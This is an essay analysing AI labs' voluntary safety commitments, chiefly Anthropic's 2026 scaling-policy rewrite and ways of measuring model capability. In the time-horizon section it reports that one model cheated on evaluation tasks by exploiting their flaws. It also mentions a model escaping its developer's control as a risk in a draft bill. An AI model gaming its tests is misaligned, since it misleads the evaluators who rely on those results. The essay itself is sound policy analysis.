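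Google's pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance raises the same difficulty. Google made it in 2018 after employees protested, and withdrew it in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford accepts that the change may have been justified, but objects that companies can withdraw such promises at any time, for any reason, with almost no consequences. In the worked example, a penalty that close to zero would change nothing.

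The temptation may grow as AI takes over more of the research. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* describes how the need for computing power now keeps developers from rushing. They have to wait for new chips and investment, and each can be fairly sure that no rival is suddenly racing ahead. If research sped up without more chips, companies might come to believe they must "rush or fall behind". A promise made before then would be more valuable, but the developer would know less about the situation it had to cover. Schelling warned of a similar bias in his own work, which he wrote only while awake and which therefore left out the view of the self that wanted to stay in bed.

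A developer can commit to a rule in advance and still respond to new information. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", from rules that set out different responses to different events. For example, a developer could promise to delay unless an outside evaluator put the expected loss below 10. It would then have to keep delaying even if rivals were catching up, but could proceed if better evidence brought the estimate below 10. The rule would still fail if the important evidence was of a kind that nobody had thought to include in it.

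The developer also needs someone to impose the penalty. Schelling's *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* mentions people who let a trustworthy friend control their calories or cigarettes. The law gives such people little help. A 1984 review of Schelling's work in Partisan Review noted that nobody can have himself locked up on a "fat farm" against his later wishes. A company has more options than a dieter because it can sign contracts with outsiders, but a policy that its own board can rewrite leaves enforcement to the people who will be tempted to break it.

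### What outsiders can check

Anyone can see that a date has passed or that a published score is above a limit, but very few people outside a company can tell whether its managers judged a risk soundly. In early 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, in *Scaling AI Safely*, criticized Anthropic for defining its next safety level partly by a "substantial" increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. Safeguards are expensive, so a developer that cared little for the spirit of its policy could exploit the ambiguity. The Federation wanted developers to put numbers on their thresholds where possible, though it acknowledged that a developer might then tick outdated boxes instead of using its judgment about what was dangerous.

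Clear limits also make it easier to notice when a developer lowers its standards. This is one of the main arguments of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another version of the twelve-company study. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that never states a tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders have trouble examining it. Stelling and colleagues accept that this discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain. But readers of a revised framework often can't tell whether the company has made a sensible correction or lowered its standards, especially if it publishes no reasons. Courts may have the same trouble,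 since California can fine developers for violating their own frameworks but it isn't yet clear exactly what counts as a violation.

When a developer makes a specific promise, outsiders can point to it if the developer later drops it. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI promised to fine-tune its models to bring out dangerous abilities and then test those versions, a promise the Federation of American Scientists singled out for praise. After OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and accused the company of quietly reducing its safety commitments, TechRider reported. He could name the missing requirement because OpenAI had written it down. No one could tell from the wording alone whether dropping the requirement made the models more dangerous, and Adler welcomed the considerable work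 that had gone into the update.

Some critics of soft commitments doubt that more precise documents would help. The AI blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants outside auditors to examine developers' risk reports, but he doubts that anyone could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. He thinks that when a company ignores the spirit of the exercise, a report can at most let readers notice. Supporters of such reports hope for more than that, although any penalty requires someone to notice first.

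Zvi also finds that Anthropic and OpenAI have not fully delivered the "employee-like access" they promised to embedded evaluators. He praises them for letting evaluators in at all, and accepts that companies have intellectual property to protect. But "employee-like" is open to dispute, because employees have different levels of access. A list of the systems and records that evaluators may open, with a date for each, would let them report exactly what was missing. A company might then grant only what is on the list, so the promise would also need a general duty to cooperate.

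### Time to prepare

The safeguards for a dangerous model may take longer to build than the model, so a developer that starts work on them only when a model crosses a threshold may have to choose between a long delay and inadequate protection. The Frontier Model Forum argues that thresholds set before development give companies and regulators time to deal with hazards such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, which may need substantial resources. Without such thresholds, it warns, safety decisions may become more ad hoc. But the benefit comes from starting early, which a developer can do without promising anything. A commitment helps only if managers would otherwise keep postponing the work, as what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests they might.

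A developer that needs nine months to secure its systems and expects a dangerous model in a year can wait three months before starting. If progress is twice as fast as expected, the model will arrive in six months, and the security work will be three months late even if it starts today. The developer can protect itself by acting on an earlier warning sign, at the risk of spending money on a danger still years away.

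Wildeford's reason for accepting that risk is that a sufficiently large AI disaster might leave no chance to learn from it. Other industries have learned from their disasters. The collapse of the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania in 1911, for example, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. OpenAI used similar reasoning to decide which dangers to prepare for in advance. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be immediate or beyond remedy. Another is that the risk must be measurable, so a danger that nobody can yet measure would not get the same preparation, however serious.

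Anthropic's delay to its next model gives some idea of the work involved. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic was also training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and gradually replacing outside software with its own. It delayed the model because it wanted a higher standard of safety for the next generation than it had at the time. If it had set that standard a year earlier, it might have moved the staff sooner and needed a shorter delay. But deciding later let Anthropic use up-to-date knowledge of its weaknesses to choose what to fix.

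Developers can't prepare specific safeguards for an ability that nobody foresees. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects new abilities to emerge as OpenAI's models improve, but he says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Better protection of model weights would help against many of the dangers these abilities could pose, so a developer can sensibly set a date for it now. It would be much harder to write a trigger for an ability that nobody has identified or built a test for.

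### Stopping together

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether competing developers follow comparable standards. With a shared threshold, each company would know when the others had to stop and what they had to do before continuing. Altman and Brockman admit, though, that interpreting any such standard will take some judgment, so companies could agree on a threshold and still disagree about whether one of them had met it.

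In the worked example, a delay costs a company 20 only because its rivals carry on. If they stopped at the same point, the cost would stay at 10 and each company would be 5 better off for delaying. A company would then delay without the threat of a penalty, as long as it had good evidence that the others had stopped too. Wildeford fears that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by breaking the agreement whatever the others do. They would be in one here if a company could gain more than 5 by being the only one to release its model. A shared numerical threshold would then help everyone see which company had broken the agreement, but someone would still have to penalize that company.

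The pauses of 2026 do not settle which description is right. Two companies accepted delays of weeks without any assurance from their rivals, which suggests that companies can tolerate short delays, but a year-long delay could be different. According to InfoCom, Amodei argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. He wants Congress to make the rules compulsory rather than rely on trust.

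OpenAI has proposed perplexity as the shared number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki explains that ordinary tests stop being useful as models learn to pass them, but OpenAI has been able to track perplexity for years. On the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Its latest models score below 0.8 and show striking new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores as a first step towards shared limits, even though they help competitors judge its progress.

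Microsoft's AI chief says that perplexity scores from different companies are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki concedes this, because developers train and test their models on different data. He also concedes that perplexity does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports. This gap is serious because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them, as Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 could have allowed nearly all of that progress without taking effect. Pachocki has proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, which would narrow the gap but require the companies to agree on more.

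Companies can also influence one another without a formal agreement, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Precise promises should be easier to copy than vague ones. But Zvi points out that recruits may give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If he is right about the standards, copying them would spread a low standard.

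Regulators can copy developers too. Wildeford describes how airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices that aviation regulators later built on, and how courts can use common industry practice to decide whether a company was negligent. Something similar may be starting in AI. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could ask a federal judge to halt a model if it could foresee that the model might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

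Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, considers a court-enforceable test far more useful than a page of voluntary principles. He also warns that companies tend to propose limits they can meet, and that much may depend on definitions, such as what makes a danger "imminent". Lawmakers can correct a lenient limit more easily when it is a number. If they think 50 people is too many, they can change the number to 10.

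## Why would a developer keep the right to revise them?

A developer that fixes its triggers in advance must keep them even if they prove mistaken, and Anthropic found mistakes in some of its own. In October 2024, thirteen months after its first policy took effect, it turned the numerical threshold for self-replication into a checkpoint that called only for more testing and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company no longer believed that such abilities justified level 3 safeguards. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

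### The rewrite of 24 February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund take this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

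Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger. The 2023 exception had covered only an extreme emergency, and Anthropic had broadened it in the second version.

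Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will promote the industry recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do alone is widest for AI that could automate research. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The argument should hold even for users backed by a leading state and for malicious employees with full access, and the controls would probably have to restrict the chief executive too. Anthropic's plans for acting alone are much more limited, mainly pursuing its Roadmap goals and publishing Risk Reports. It says it cannot guarantee alone that AI this advanced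 will be safe.

Anthropic cites competition as its reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

| Subject | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
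| Safeguards that are not ready | Pause, unless the exception for competitors applied | Delay only in two competitive situations |
| Protecting model weights from state attackers | Required for more capable future models | Recommended to the industry; Anthropic's own security projects are targets |
| A model that can do a junior researcher's job | Write a case that the risks are acceptably low | No such duty; a similar case recommended to the industry at a higher level of ability |
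| Level 3 safeguards already in use | Required | Still required |
| Reports on the overall risk from its models | No regular report | Every three to six months |

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix on competitors describes the two situations in which Anthropic must delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

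Anthropic must delay in two cases. In the first, it is clearly ahead, and must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that argument, and must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

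Anthropic makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards. If a competitor introduces a significantly better one that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic and a careless rival reach this level together. The pressure to hurry would probably be greatest in that case. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Because the promises require clear or strong evidence, the company is free to continue when it is uncertain.

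Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company may find that the industry is creating a high level of risk and still go ahead, partly because its own models add little to that risk. It must then report publicly what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

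Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop developing a dangerous model, but did not commit to continuing. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* therefore overstated the change when it reported that Anthropic would not stop if a competitor had already released a comparable model.

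### Karnofsky's defense

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and wrote the 2024 account of if-then commitments. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began pushing for a rewrite the next month, and led the work on version 3.0. When Anthropic published it, he defended it at length in his own name.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked when it required something difficult but achievable. For level 3, Anthropic had to make its models resist jailbreaks that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and he believes the company would not have managed it without something like the policy.

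He is less sure about security. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures against the theft of model weights, such as limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and he worries that the company neglected many smaller, duller improvements. Anthropic later fixed thousands of problems in its internal systems, which suggests he had reason to worry.

The next level was harder still because it would probably have required Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement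 would not apply soon.

The policy also discouraged honest assessment, because Anthropic would have had to stop or slow its work if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. But when Anthropic decided on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for a junior researcher's work, it admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it abolished that threshold two weeks later.

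Karnofsky also found thresholds less clear than he had expected. Anthropic introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks Anthropic would look deluded if it paused during that period to raise the alarm.

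He also thinks that a company that paused alone would lose a lot for little benefit. Some competitors are close enough behind to take advantage of its pause, and they might find it easier to raise money and recruit. A company that could win the race is also in a better position to propose that everyone slow down. For these reasons he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. But rivals would exploit a lone pause in a prisoner's dilemma too, so his argument also depends on the claim that some of them would not stop even if the others did. He offers little public evidence for this claim and declines to name the companies.

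Finally, Karnofsky argues that people had misunderstood the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky had wanted policies that would push companies to build safeguards, give regulators something to copy and help people agree about the risks. METR's original proposal let a developer continue in some circumstances if its rivals posed an unacceptable danger, provided it admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. He thinks it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but it shouldn't be hard to change every policy.

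### What the critics reply

Williams and Freund mainly object that the rewrite makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing one without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. A pause would also have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They don't expect the same effect from a report that admits to a high risk and justifies the release anyway.

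They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports. Karnofsky replies that no leading developer would have slowed down significantly because of such a policy, so admitting this does little harm. He thinks waiting until the promise became inconvenient would have been worse, since competitors would then have learned that a company can drop its commitments whenever they become inconvenient.

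Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their work several months later. These voluntary delays weaken Karnofsky's case that a company acting alone would gain little, since Anthropic evidently thought a delay of at least six weeks was worthwhile. They do not refute his prediction, which concerned pauses that a policy required.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that people had relied on the old promises. He thanks Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep them, but still considers them broken, and he thinks this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. In a second post under the same title, he describes the new policy as a plan of action whose central principle is trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time. That is a fair description of how Anthropic will decide whether to build or release a dangerous model, but it is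 too sweeping for the Risk Reports, since anyone can see whether Anthropic publishes them on schedule.

Karnofsky answers that Anthropic can't revise the policy whenever it likes, because the rewrite took about a year of hard work. He wants future changes to meet some resistance, though less than this one did. But the resistance he describes came from inside the company, so outsiders can't observe it or count on it next time.

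Williams and Freund find the trade-off closer than Zvi does. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. As they see it, the alternatives to the rewrite were to keep the promise and fall behind, or to keep it and use the exception for competitors. The exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They conclude that it was better to drop the promise openly, but they would have liked firmer commitments in its place, such as board approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of ability.

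Karnofsky is wary of even a narrower promise to pause. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause on its own, and has written about them privately. But they depend on the political situation and on what evidence would persuade people, and he doubts he could turn them into a reliable rule. He has said he may publish a version of what he wrote. Even if it were not binding, outsiders could use it to ask Anthropic why it had not paused if those circumstances arose.

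Anthropic argues that it isn't practical for any company to be careful alone. Williams and Freund reply that it should therefore campaign harder for regulation that covers them all. A commenter on Karnofsky's defense had expected the weaker commitments but was saddened that he seemed to be shirking responsibility for regulation. Karnofsky says he too is disappointed by the lack of political interest, but he thinks the rewrite at least correctly signals to regulators that they cannot leave the problem to the companies. Amodei's 30 November proposal for mandatory thresholds partly addresses the criticism that Anthropic should do more to promote regulation.

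### The revisions since February

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. The judgments in the last column of the table are based on the wording and sometimes differ from Anthropic's own description.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefined the automated research threshold; stated that Anthropic may pause when the policy does not require it | Mostly clarified |
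| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; guaranteed it regular briefings | Tightened |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons; changed when a model needs its own risk analysis | Mixed, but looser on balance |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Made the automated research threshold harder to meet; let fewer employees see full Risk Reports; required Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mostly loosened |

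The April changes to the Trust's powers are the clearest case of tightening. Anthropic had previously promised only to consult the Trust when choosing reviewers, but it now needs the Trust's approval, which gives people other than its managers a veto.

The May change to the weapons threshold is harder to classify. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a team, such as one with moderate resources and expert support, to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Now a model must be able to replace the experts such a project would otherwise have to recruit, of whom there are perhaps hundreds worldwide. The weapons need only be as destructive as COVID-19, so the threshold is stricter in that respect. But a model that greatly helps an expert team without replacing those experts might have crossed the old threshold and would not cross the new one. Anthropic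 said the new wording better matched the danger it was worried about.

Until July, Anthropic promised to give its unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Now it must give them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited its rapid growth and the sensitivity of some information, which are plausible reasons, but fewer employees can now notice when the public version leaves out something important. Anthropic must also now disclose each redaction, which partly makes up for this, though it said its previous report had already met that standard.

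### Comparing a fixed rule with a revisable one

The choice between fixed and revisable rules depends on which mistakes are more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer sets a threshold today and cannot change it. If the threshold has a 0.4 probability of being wrong, and a wrong threshold causes a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

Another developer may revise its threshold as evidence arrives. That reduces the probability of an honest mistake to 0.1, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. But with probability q, the developer loosens the threshold for self-serving reasons, which also causes a loss of 10. Its total expected loss is therefore 1 + 10q. The revisable threshold is better only if 1 + 10q is less than 4, so q must be below 0.3.

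The limit on q depends on the assumptions. A self-serving change may do more damage than an honest mistake, because the developer makes it just when the danger is growing. But a fixed threshold may tempt a developer to misjudge its own models, as Karnofsky feared. If this happens with probability 0.2 and causes the same loss of 10, it adds 2 to the expected loss from the fixed rule.

| Illustrative case | Loss with a fixed threshold | Loss with a revisable threshold | Revision is better if |
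|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 1 + 10q | q is below 0.3 |
| A self-serving change costs 20 | 4 | 1 + 20q | q is below 0.15 |
| The fixed threshold tempts the developer to misjudge its models | 6 | 1 + 10q | q is below 0.5 |

Karnofsky's best argument is in the last row. A company that cannot change its threshold can still decide that its model has not reached it. If the company does its own testing, a fixed rule may tempt it to interpret the results favorably instead of rewriting the policy.

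Frequent revisions make it harder to keep q low, because q is the chance that at least one revision over the threshold's life is self-serving. Suppose a developer revises the threshold four times, and each revision has the same independent chance of being self-serving. To keep q below 0.3, that chance must be below about 8.5 per cent, since 1 − 0.915⁴ is about 0.3.

### How likely is a self-serving revision?

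Nobody has measured q, and the published evidence is only indirect. The timing of some changes suggests that q could be high. Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard just before first applying it, and removed the threshold for junior research work soon after admitting how hard it was to rule out that a model had reached it. But developers often discover a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it, which is also when complying becomes burdensome. An honest developer and a self-serving one might therefore revise their policies at the same time.

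The direction of the changes is weak evidence of why a developer makes them. A developer that revised its rules only because it had learned from experience should sometimes find that they were too lenient. Anthropic strengthened its outside reviews and kept its existing safeguards through the February rewrite. But its changes to the thresholds for future models have mostly made them harder to cross or reduced the consequences of crossing them. Self-interest could explain this, but so could original thresholds that were too cautious.

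Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence of good faith. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Nothing in the appendix on competitors appears to have required the pause. This shows that Anthropic sometimes uses its freedom to be more careful than it has promised. The pause is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would behave if a rival were about to overtake it, because Anthropic chose when to pause.

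According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, Anthropic announced in November, shortly before its planned stock market listing, that it had activated part of its safety policy. If the summary is accurate, the company gave investors unwelcome news when it had a strong reason to keep quiet. Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to be candid once a finding of danger no longer forced it to stop.

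In its one rule aimed at self-serving changes, Anthropic says it will try not to make its Roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them. It could extend this rule to its capability thresholds and publish, with each revision, a list of any existing models that would have crossed the old threshold but do not cross the new one. For the weapons threshold it rewrote in May, the list would show whether the new wording spared Anthropic from applying safeguards to a model it already had.

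## Can capability be measured precisely enough to set off a commitment?

A numerical threshold works only if people can agree on a model's score. Developers, lawmakers and researchers have proposed four main measures: the computing power used in training, the length of the tasks a model can complete, the speed of AI research, and how well a model predicts text. All four can be used to distinguish a weak model from a much stronger one, but they are far less reliable for a model close to the threshold, which is when a developer most needs to know whether it must act.

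### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶.

For a model that uses all its weights on every piece of text, a common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

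Tokens are the words and parts of words into which a model divides text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take just over the threshold.

A developer can calculate this figure before training begins, and an auditor can check it against records of the chips used. None of the other three measures gives such early warning. But the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model every year. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A developer could then build an equally capable model and stay below California's threshold.

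*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) describes large gains in mathematics and science during 2025 that came mostly without larger training runs, as developers learned to train models to reason through problems. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani).

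Experts disagree about how much to rely on compute. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 specialists in AI research and policy about 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. Some respondents valued compute thresholds because outsiders can verify them, while others thought developers could get around them. But respondents widely agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable. Compute works better as a filter for choosing which models to test more closely.

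### Time horizon

METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring what a model can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person t hours is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2. If b is 1, the model completes a task four times as long as its horizon 1/(1 + 4) = 20 per cent of the time.

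The estimate becomes unreliable when a model can do nearly all the tasks, because few hard ones remain for finding where it starts to fail. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. METR's result could not have shown whether Mythos Preview required them, because the model's time horizon might have been far below 24 hours or more than 48 hours.

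OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem, because it sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in a task. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those runs. More than one method is reasonable, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding the flaw may take skill that matters for security. If the trigger were 24 hours, the scoring method would determine whether the developer had to act, so the commitment would have to specify the method in advance.

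A four-hour trigger would have been easy to apply, since every one of these estimates put both models above it. A time horizon can therefore work as a trigger if the threshold is well within the range of the available tests. The developer would have to act earlier than it might like, and it would need longer tasks before it could set the next threshold. That may be difficult, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

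### The speed of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. In April, the company clarified that this did not mean researchers' productivity. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. By these estimates, Anthropic would have far exceeded a factor of two if the threshold had measured productivity, but it was just short because the threshold measures the speed of progress.

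Both figures could be roughly right. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, all the work together takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, which is about 1.85 times as fast. Research also includes waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, worked through a similar problem with Anthropic's figures on code output and noted that some of his colleagues disputed his assumptions.

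Employees may also overestimate the help they get. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

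METR had much better evidence for its November report, having spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's broader judgment was that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

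The threshold of 2 lies inside both ranges, and small changes in method could move the estimate across it. The estimate of 1.9 is the recent rate of progress divided by the earlier one. If METR had overestimated the earlier rate by 5 per cent, the correct figure would be 1.9 ÷ 0.95 = 2. The estimate also depends on the choice of models. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when more internal models, which the public cannot use or test, were added.

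Each point on an index also may not represent the same gain in ability. If recent improvements raise test scores more than equally large older ones did, progress will seem to accelerate even when it is steady. METR warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and not to messier work.

Anthropic and METR described much the same evidence differently. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR thought "roughly two" would have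 been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, after reading her colleagues' work, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by exactly how much. He promised that the company would report on where it stood against its policy.

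Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details could show competitors how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions mean the public must take METR's word for a finding that important safeguards may depend on.

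Another Anthropic measure, the share of its AI research that Claude leads, might seem easier to use. Anthropic rates tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the AL4 share rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

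A developer could promise to act when that share reached 50 per cent. But the measured share would depend on how the developer divided the work into tasks and who rated them, and companies have no standard method for either. A model could also lead half of the tasks without doubling the speed of research, if people still did the slowest ones.

### Perplexity

Developers calculate perplexity on a text that the model did not see in training. The standard formula, as given in *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation*, is:

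Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens in the text, and P is the probability the model assigned to each of them, given the tokens before it. Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

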